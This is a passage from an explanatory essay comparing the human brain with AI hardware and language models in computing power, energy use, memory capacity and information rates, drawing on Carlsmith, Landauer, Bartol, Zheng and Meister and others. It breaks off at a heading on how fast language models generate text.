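To avoid the details of neurons, the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before sending them to the brain. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, a task engineers understood, and judged that a computer could do this with about 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain, he estimated about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

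Each step of this estimate is open to doubt. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of Carlsmith's findings, notes that the retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural network figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

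Carlsmith tries the same approach with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He supposes that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the brain uses 1% of its visual cortex for the task, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of all its neurons. Dividing 10¹² by that share of all neurons gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

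He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence. Still, getting far above 10¹⁷ this way would take rather extreme assumptions.

### The energy ceiling

According to Landauer's principle, a computing step that erases one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory element into a fixed state regardless of its earlier state. Two possible earlier states then lead to the same final state, and the information that distinguished them must go elsewhere, in practice into the surroundings as heat.

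At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Converting this to FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. If each erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit operations, and about 10¹⁹ if each operation erased as many bits as in today's multiplier circuits.

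The ceiling limits how many bits a brain can erase, but a computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases very few. In theory, a machine could do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that the computing power needed is far below the ceiling. He cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Cannell's claim that the brain works close to a physical minimum is compatible with this, because his minimum also includes the energy needed to switch reliably and to send signals along wires.

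### Inferring computation from communication

A computer with fast processors and slow connections wastes much of its processing power, so a well-designed computer roughly balances processing and communication speed. If the brain is similarly balanced, the amount of information it moves may indicate how much it computes.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies this idea using a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links per second a machine can follow through a large random network. If every spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Eight supercomputers had around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. A brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

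Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's communication is no better than a V100's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The method's answers therefore differ by a factor of about 100 or more, depending on which machines one compares with the brain. Nobody has shown that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as any of these machines, and Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage further work.

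### Why published estimates differ so much

AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Most of this spread comes from differences in how much of the brain's detail each author models. The table shows how the computing requirement grows with that detail, using Carlsmith's calculations and a 2008 study of whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The last column divides each figure by the 16-bit rating of NVIDIA's Rubin chip, 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

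| What the model includes | Source | FLOP/s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per spike arrival | Carlsmith | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | less than 1 |
| Up to 100 operations per spike arrival | Carlsmith | up to 10¹⁷ | up to 25 |
| Spiking neural network | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸ | 250 |
| Each neuron as a seven-layer network | Carlsmith | 2 × 10²¹ | 500,000 |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²² | 2.5 million |
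| Chemistry inside cells (the "metabolome") | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10²⁵ | 2.5 billion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10⁴³ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the level of detail needed lay somewhere between a spiking neural network and the metabolome, which would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. This range differs from Carlsmith's partly because he estimates what a machine would need to produce the same results as a brain, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimate what it would need to copy a brain's inner workings.

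*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. A superhuman AI would not have to emulate anyone, so Carlsmith's question is more relevant for comparing its hardware with the brain's.

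Scientists still don't know which biological details an emulation needs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 Carlsmith found no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm. A shortage of computing power can't explain such slow progress with 302 neurons. Researchers lack data on how the cells behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a severe shortage of such data for brain models in general. Using simplified neurons, researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large GPU clusters. The main hardware limits on mammal-scale simulations are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power.

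Ma and Guo (2026) use a different method from all of these in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They model the brain as clusters of neurons arranged in spheres, a shape they chose because it minimises energy use. In their simulations, the clusters settled into long, repeating patterns of electrical activity. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in these patterns, not just in individual synapses. They calculate a maximum computing power of 1.72 × 10¹⁸ or 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, depending on the conversion, and present the higher figure as their main result.

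They support their estimate with Landauer's principle. They calculate that computing at that rate would require at least 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so they conclude that it is 79% efficient and that the agreement supports their model. But the 2.37 watts depends on every operation erasing 128 bits, and a different number of bits would give a different efficiency. With their lower estimate of computing power, the minimum falls to 0.65 watts and the efficiency to 22%. The neurons in one of their simulated clusters also fired 167 times a second on average, about a hundred times the rate that Lennie's energy figures allow for the brain as a whole. Their result is an upper estimate from one untested theory, and it gives little reason to abandon Carlsmith's range.

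Ma and Guo describe the brain as equal to 78,000 of the latest GPUs. That implies 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per GPU, less than a tenth of what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. About 1,600 Rubin chips would be enough to match their figure for the brain at the chips' 16-bit rating, but AI chips are much slower at the high-precision arithmetic in which Ma and Guo state that figure.

### Chips, data centres and brain-equivalents

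When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost around $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of what he considers probably enough for a human-level mind. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a Rubin chip reaches four times that. If his central estimate is right, a single AI chip has had enough raw computing power for such a mind since 2022, though not enough memory if the mind needs as much storage as a brain. Reaching the top of his plausible range would take 25 Rubin chips at their rated speed.

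*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) bases its estimates for whole data centres on their electricity use. It assumes that AI hardware in real use performs about 10¹² operations per joule, well below the makers' ratings, because chips wait for data and stand idle some of the time. It puts the brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (range 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷), so one "brain-equivalent" of computing takes 10 kilowatts (range 1 to 100).

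A large data-centre site in his paper draws 1.2 gigawatts. After the 1.3-fold overhead he allows for cooling and power conversion, it could sustain about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That equals about 92,000 brains, or 9,200 to 920,000 across his range of estimates for the brain. Carlsmith thinks one brain very probably needs less than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even if it needed that much, the largest AI sites would have roughly the raw computing power to match it.

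Sharma uses the same steps for the whole world:

1. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts.
2. Dividing by 1.3 leaves about 36 gigawatts for the computers themselves.
3. Between 5% and 30% of that went to AI, or roughly 2 to 11 gigawatts.
4. At 10¹² operations per joule, AI computing totalled between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, this equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. Sharma gives a range of 10⁵ to 10⁷ to allow for uncertainty about the brain, although his inputs allow a figure as low as about 18,000. He puts the combined error of such estimates at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 30 to 100 either way. Elsewhere he writes of "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents, which his calculation doesn't support. The world has added a lot of AI hardware since 2024, so the number is now higher.

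Sharma projects 10 million to 100 million brain-equivalents in 2030, based on a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours that year. At today's chip efficiency and his central estimate of the brain's computing power, that electricity would supply only about 2 to 5 million brain-equivalents, even if AI used up to 60% of it. His projection requires more efficient chips, or a brain that needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

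The number of separate AI systems running on this hardware can be very different from the number of brain-equivalents. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) defines digital minds as AI systems with observable traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they would be conscious. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that spans several orders of magnitude.

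Shiller bases this estimate partly on likely demand and partly on the supply of chips. In his median case, most digital minds would be consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. They wouldn't each need a brain's worth of hardware all day, since one model on one cluster might hold the conversations of a hundred virtual friends. He therefore expects people's interest in and comfort with such products to limit the numbers more than computing power does. His count includes systems with modest abilities, so it is not a forecast of hundreds of millions of artificial experts.

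### Energy per operation and per word

The brain's clearest advantage is its low power use. A Rubin chip draws about 2 kilowatts, as much as a hundred brains. But the chip may also do more work per second, so the fair comparison is energy per unit of work.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, compares a spike crossing a synapse with one multiplication in a chip. He assumes that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and a power use of 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. In a survey of 170 AI chips, most fell below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or exceeded it.

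The brain's lead in energy efficiency depends on whether chips are rated at their peak or in real use. Sharma lists NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, at a peak of about 40 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, slightly above the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. That figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. For real use, Sharma assumes 1 trillion operations per second per watt, which would make the brain 3.5 to 35 times more efficient.

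How one counts the brain's operations matters even more. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, whereas Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply only 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴. On Sharma's count, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times more efficient than AI hardware in real use. If a synapse does much more than one multiplication, the larger efficiency gap is the better estimate, but a machine also needs more computing power to match a brain.

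Olin-Ammentorp extrapolates from past trends that a multiplication in a chip could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within about a decade. But progress isn't steady. By Sharma's figures, the Rubin chip performs about 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, down from about 40 trillion for the earlier B200, because its power use rose faster than its speed. NVIDIA bases its claim of better efficiency on faster memory and connections, which reduce the energy used to move data.

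Language models already use less energy than the brain when the comparison is per word instead of per operation. People converse at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA chips and found that the models used clearly less. He assumed two tokens per word, which is more than English text usually needs, so he probably overstated the models' energy use. However, reasoning models also generate hidden tokens, which raise their energy use per visible word.

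The result also depends on serving many users at once, which spreads the energy used to read the model's weights over many texts. When only a few texts are processed together, the energy per word rises steeply. A brain achieves its efficiency with a single conversation, while also keeping a body alive and processing sight and sound on the same 20 watts.

The brain's advantage is much greater in learning. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use, about 100 watts, toward human learning and calculates that 25 years of life take around 22 megawatt-hours, about as much as training a model with 10 billion weights. Sharma estimates that one of the largest training runs of 2026 uses about 83 gigawatt-hours, or about what 3,800 people use in their first 25 years. However, the developer uses this energy only once for all copies of the model.

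## Memory: synapses, model weights and what people retain

In 1950 Alan Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, according to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). Modern estimates differ just as widely, mainly because researchers use two methods that measure different things. One multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the number of bits each could hold, which gives tens or hundreds of terabytes. The other tests how much people remember, which gives a few hundred megabytes. A language model with a trillion weights falls between the two, so whether it has more memory than a person depends on the method.

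### Counting synapses

The usual figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which examined how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. That strength depends on the past activity of the two neurons the synapse connects. When one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, both have the same history and ought to be equally strong, so any difference between them indicates imprecision.

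The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. At each synapse, they measured the volume of the spine head, a small bulb on the dendrite. This volume correlates closely with the synapse's strength. They found ten suitable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. In a typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was 8.3% of their mean, and small synapses matched as closely as large ones. Seventeen random pairs would match this well about once in 5,000 tries.

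The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted how many sizes in that range could be distinguished if an ideal observer had to assign a synapse to the right size 69% of the time. At that accuracy, each size must be about 17% larger than the one below it, which gives log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26 sizes. Picking out one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

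At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's capacity would be about 59 terabytes with 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 590 terabytes with 10¹⁵. The Salk Institute, where Bartol works, announced the result as "at least a petabyte" (1,000 terabytes), which would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses. Sharma also uses a petabyte, but mistakes the 4.7 for the number of distinguishable strengths, which would give only 2.2 bits per synapse.

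The brain may not be able to use all this precision, because synapses are unreliable and many spikes have no effect on the next cell. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse responding to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they observed. At one spike per second, that takes 22 minutes.

Synapses elsewhere in the brain may also store less. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* examined one type of neuron in the visual cortex of mice. The sizes of the synapses between these neurons fitted a model with a two-valued part (roughly, small or large) and a continuous part. Paired synapses tended to match in the two-valued part but not in the continuous one. If only the matching part records the neurons' history, each synapse stores about one bit. A brain with only such synapses would then hold 12.5 to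 125 terabytes.

*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* arrives at one bit per synapse by a different method. It assigns 5 to 10 bits to a synapse's strength and choice of partners combined, then divides by ten because the brain probably stores the same information many times over. Even a correct count of possible states gives only an upper bound. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* notes that an observer with direct access to every synapse could read all that information, but a brain has to retrieve it through spikes.

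Two recent papers depart from this approach. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, more than 12,000 times the top of the synapse-based range. They base this on the same untested theory of electrical patterns as their estimate of computing power. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, doubts that synapses hold lasting memories. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, but memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis dismantles the relevant synapses. Cook speculates that neurons store memories through the machinery that reads their DNA. Few neuroscientists share this view, but if he is right, counting synapses does not measure the brain's capacity for lasting memories.

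### Testing what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the energy principle) estimated human memory without using anatomy. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the procedure. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they often answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

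A person who retains two bits per second for 16 hours a day over seventy years would accumulate about 2.9 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes. Merkle puts the lifetime total at "somewhat over" 10⁹ bits and considers this estimate accurate to within a factor of ten.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) summarises other methods Landauer used. In one, he supposed that the brain files each picture under a random code. If the codes are short, a new picture will often have the same code as an old one and wrongly seem familiar, so how often people make this mistake indicates how long the codes must be. This gave 10 to 14 bits per picture, and a later large experiment by other researchers gave 13.8. In another, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and counted 30 to 50 bits for each. All his estimates of total memory were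 around 10⁹ bits.

Some later papers give a much higher number for Landauer's estimate. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (Knight, 2025) puts it at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, at least 10,000 times the lower figure. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since Merkle reports it, as do Mollica and Piantadosi, and it fits a rate of two bits per second.

Landauer's estimate leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle. It covers what people remember, which is only weak evidence of how much the brain could hold. He made that distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

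A more generous limit comes from the rate at which people take in information. One recent estimate puts human thought and behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Cook notes that a person who took in information at that rate for a hundred years, without sleeping or forgetting, would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the 10 bits apply to deliberate thought and omit the unconscious control of movement. If they are right, the 4 gigabytes also omit much of what people learn about moving.

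An estimate for a single skill makes such small totals easier to believe. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits (1.6 megabytes) about the language, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million bits. Nearly all of this is word meanings. They assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that it takes 300 bits to distinguish each one's meaning from other possible meanings. The sounds of the words take another 400,000 bits, and grammar takes only about 700.

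The number of synapses is about 500,000 to 5 million times Landauer's estimate. Some of the difference must be redundancy, and some must be skills and habits of perception that memory tests don't measure. The tests also count only the information needed to choose the right answer, whereas a brain may use far more synapses to make that answer available quickly and in many contexts. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes to the difference.

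### What a model's weights hold

A trillion 16-bit weights take up 2 terabytes, or half a terabyte if compressed to 4 bits each. A model's file size also overstates how much it remembers, but researchers can measure the difference much more directly than in a brain.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The researchers measured how much a model had memorised by how many fewer bits it took to write down the sequences with the model's help. As they increased the data, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

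Real text is different because it has patterns. Once the models had more text than they could memorise, they retained fewer details of individual passages and began to learn patterns that also applied to new text. Developers train modern models far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has room for about one five-hundredth of a bit per token, so it can't have stored most of its training text word for word.

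The table compares these quantities.

| Quantity | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 59–590 terabytes |
| Synapses at 1 bit each | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 12.5–125 terabytes |
| A trillion 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 terabytes |
| Data a trillion weights could memorise | 3.6 × 10¹² | 450 gigabytes |
| A century of intake at 10 bits per second | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.9 gigabytes |
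| Lifetime memory by Landauer's tests | about 10⁹ | about 125 megabytes |
| Knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.6 megabytes |

At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain has 30 to 300 times the raw storage capacity of a single model with a trillion 16-bit weights. Even at one bit per synapse, it has at least six times as much. However, the model could memorise about 3,600 times as much information as Landauer estimated a person retains, and over 100 times the most that a person could take in over a century at 10 bits per second.

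The second comparison is uneven because it sets what a model could memorise against what people did remember. It also assumes that 3.6 bits per weight holds for a trillion weights, although the models in that experiment had at most 20 million. Other researchers had earlier found about 2 bits per weight, which would reduce the model's total to 250 gigabytes, still far more than people remembered.

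Tests of factual knowledge support the link between weights and memory in much larger models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 increasingly obscure questions. Among the 93 models whose size was public, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability per weight has improved quickly. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but the year an obscure museum opened can't be deduced and has to be stored, which takes about nine bits. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably identify the field of a little-cited computer scientist and name a real piece of their work.

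### Exact recall, copying and expansion

A language model's weights don't give it the perfect recall that computers are known for. Li asked several models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but generated false names for its challenges. A model that can search files or the web can quote them word for word, because the text is stored in full. The machine's advantage in exact recall therefore comes from the whole system, including its storage. A person with a notebook can also look up exact text, but more slowly.

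The machine has an unqualified advantage in copying, since an operator can duplicate 2 terabytes of weights but nobody can read out a person's synapses.

An AI's memory is also easy to expand. Operators can add disks, and developers can train a larger model or attach extra weights to an existing one. These extra weights are often a LoRA adapter, a small set that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter for one model could store at least 2 bits per added weight. At that rate, an adapter with 100 million weights would hold 25 megabytes of new material, a fifth of Landauer's estimate for a human lifetime.

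### Working memory and context windows

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind while thinking. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. Bostrom puts it at four or five. But an item can be large, and *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites research showing that the size of these "chunks" varies with expertise. A chess master can remember a familiar arrangement of several pieces as one item, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

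The nearest counterpart in a language model is the context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. By 2025, several companies offered windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. No person could hold that much in mind, so the machine's advantage is enormous if one simply counts items.

The count exaggerates the practical difference, though. A context window is more like a set of open books than like working memory, because the model consults the text again for each new token. People also consult documents as they work, and they draw on long-term memory for whatever they already understand. The model's main advantage is that it can consult all the text at once, whereas a person has to look through it page by page.

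### Learning from a single experience

People can remember an event for decades after experiencing it once. Language models are far slower to store information in their weights. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so even in a dataset of four million sequences, each one appeared about 500 times. Li cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a trillion weights and a hundred passes through the data.

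A model can use a new fact immediately if it is in the context window, but loses access to it once the text is gone. Software can save notes and put them back into the window later, so an assistant can use a remark its user made once, months before, without any change to its weights. This narrows the human advantage for facts that fit into a note. It probably helps less with skills, since written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. Mineault and colleagues still counted lifelong learning among the weaknesses of AI in 2026, so people seem to keep an advantage in turning a few experiences into lasting ability.

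## Measured information rates of people and language models

Cook used a rate of 10 bits per second to calculate that a century of experience would fit into 4 gigabytes. That rate comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), in which two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology collected timed measurements of human performance from almost a century of research and converted them to bits per second. Language models also produce text at a measurable rate, so the same unit allows a direct, if crude, comparison with people.

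### How human behaviour comes to about 10 bits per second

The measure depends on how many different things a person could do in the next second, counting only differences that matter to the task. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister says that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in a second. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely strings takes about ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. The measure ignores whether a key goes down after 91 or 92 milliseconds, because the text is the same either way.

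The information in a second of behaviour is H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, the average number of bits needed to specify what the person does. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. Zheng and Meister subtract this remainder as noise. If someone copies a manuscript without errors, the manuscript fully determines the keystrokes, so H(A|C) is zero.

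A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so a random keystroke would carry about five bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

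Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters. But few people reach 120 words a minute. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

To check whether slow hand movements explain such low rates, Zheng and Meister looked at competitions in which players solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it from memory, so perception and movement happen at separate times. In 2023 the American player Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in another 7.3. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵. (Zheng and Meister print 10¹⁶, evidently a slip.) Cherry therefore had to take in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. By the same calculation, he carried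 out the solution at about 9 bits per second, so his rate was only slightly higher when he didn't need to move his hands quickly.

The table gives a selection of their results.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | Up to ten equally likely lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
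| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Information per syllable × syllables per second | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second tests | 30–50 |

The rates run from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is a typical order of magnitude rather than a constant. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives a range of about 5 to 20, which omits the three highest entries. Some of the spread comes from the method of counting. Listeners keep up with speakers, but the estimate for speaking is three times the estimate for listening because it includes much of the redundancy that the listening estimate removes. Reading is faster than typing,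 but 28 to 45 characters a second is a fast reading speed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second at one bit per character.

At least one of Zheng and Meister's estimates seems too low. They estimate 7 bits per second for the best Tetris players, assuming 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces a second. But choosing among 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second, which is still within the range of the table. They say many of their figures are probably reliable to within a factor of two.

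Laboratory tests of simpler skills give similar or lower rates. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates the capacity of cognitive control, the general-purpose system that handles uncertain or conflicting information, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

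Far more information enters the senses than is expressed in behaviour. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 × 10⁹ for the whole eye. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹ and conclude that a person uses about one bit in every 100 million. The ratio depends on where the input is measured, because the retina compresses the image before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the optic nerve at 10⁸ bits per second or less, and a study that scaled up recordings from guinea pigs estimated the output of the human retina at about 10⁷. Even the lowest of these figures is a million times the rate of behaviour.

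Nobody has explained this gap. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so a shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason. Zheng and Meister point out that the senses process many things in parallel, whereas deliberate thought deals with one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch quickly among many small tasks, such as the 45 steps of making tea, but they call this very speculative.

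### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate omits the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), he and Andrew Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

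How much higher the rate would be depends on how finely one describes the body. Suppose a description covers 20 joints, each in one of 8 positions that can change 10 times a second. If every combination of positions is equally likely, specifying them all takes 20 × log₂ 8 × 10, or 600 bits per second. But a walker's legs move in a repeating pattern, so the true rate for this description of posture must be lower. A finer description would raise it.

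Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes. If a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, expecting lines within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good reply to the idea that people absorb huge amounts of detail without noticing, but it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, which concerns the control of movement from moment to moment.

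The two positions are easier to reconcile if they describe different levels of control. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates this with a Rubik's cube. A skilled player decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which practised sequence to use. Each turn then requires precise finger control, with constant corrections from touch and sight, to carry out a choice the player has already made. The 10 bits cover only the choices. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, and calls the argument for it "pretty airtight".

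Zheng and Meister regard people's feeling that they think much faster than they can act or speak as an illusion. In their view, a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it seems as though all of them were present at once. Jiang is more cautious, because every existing measurement comes from behaviour produced through an ordinary body. It is still unknown how much faster an inner stream of plans or meanings might run, though he gives reasons to doubt that it is orders of magnitude faster.

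The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for language, reading and deliberate choice, which are also the human abilities that language models imitate, but it would be a poor one for comparing a robot's movements with a dancer's.

### How fast language models generate text

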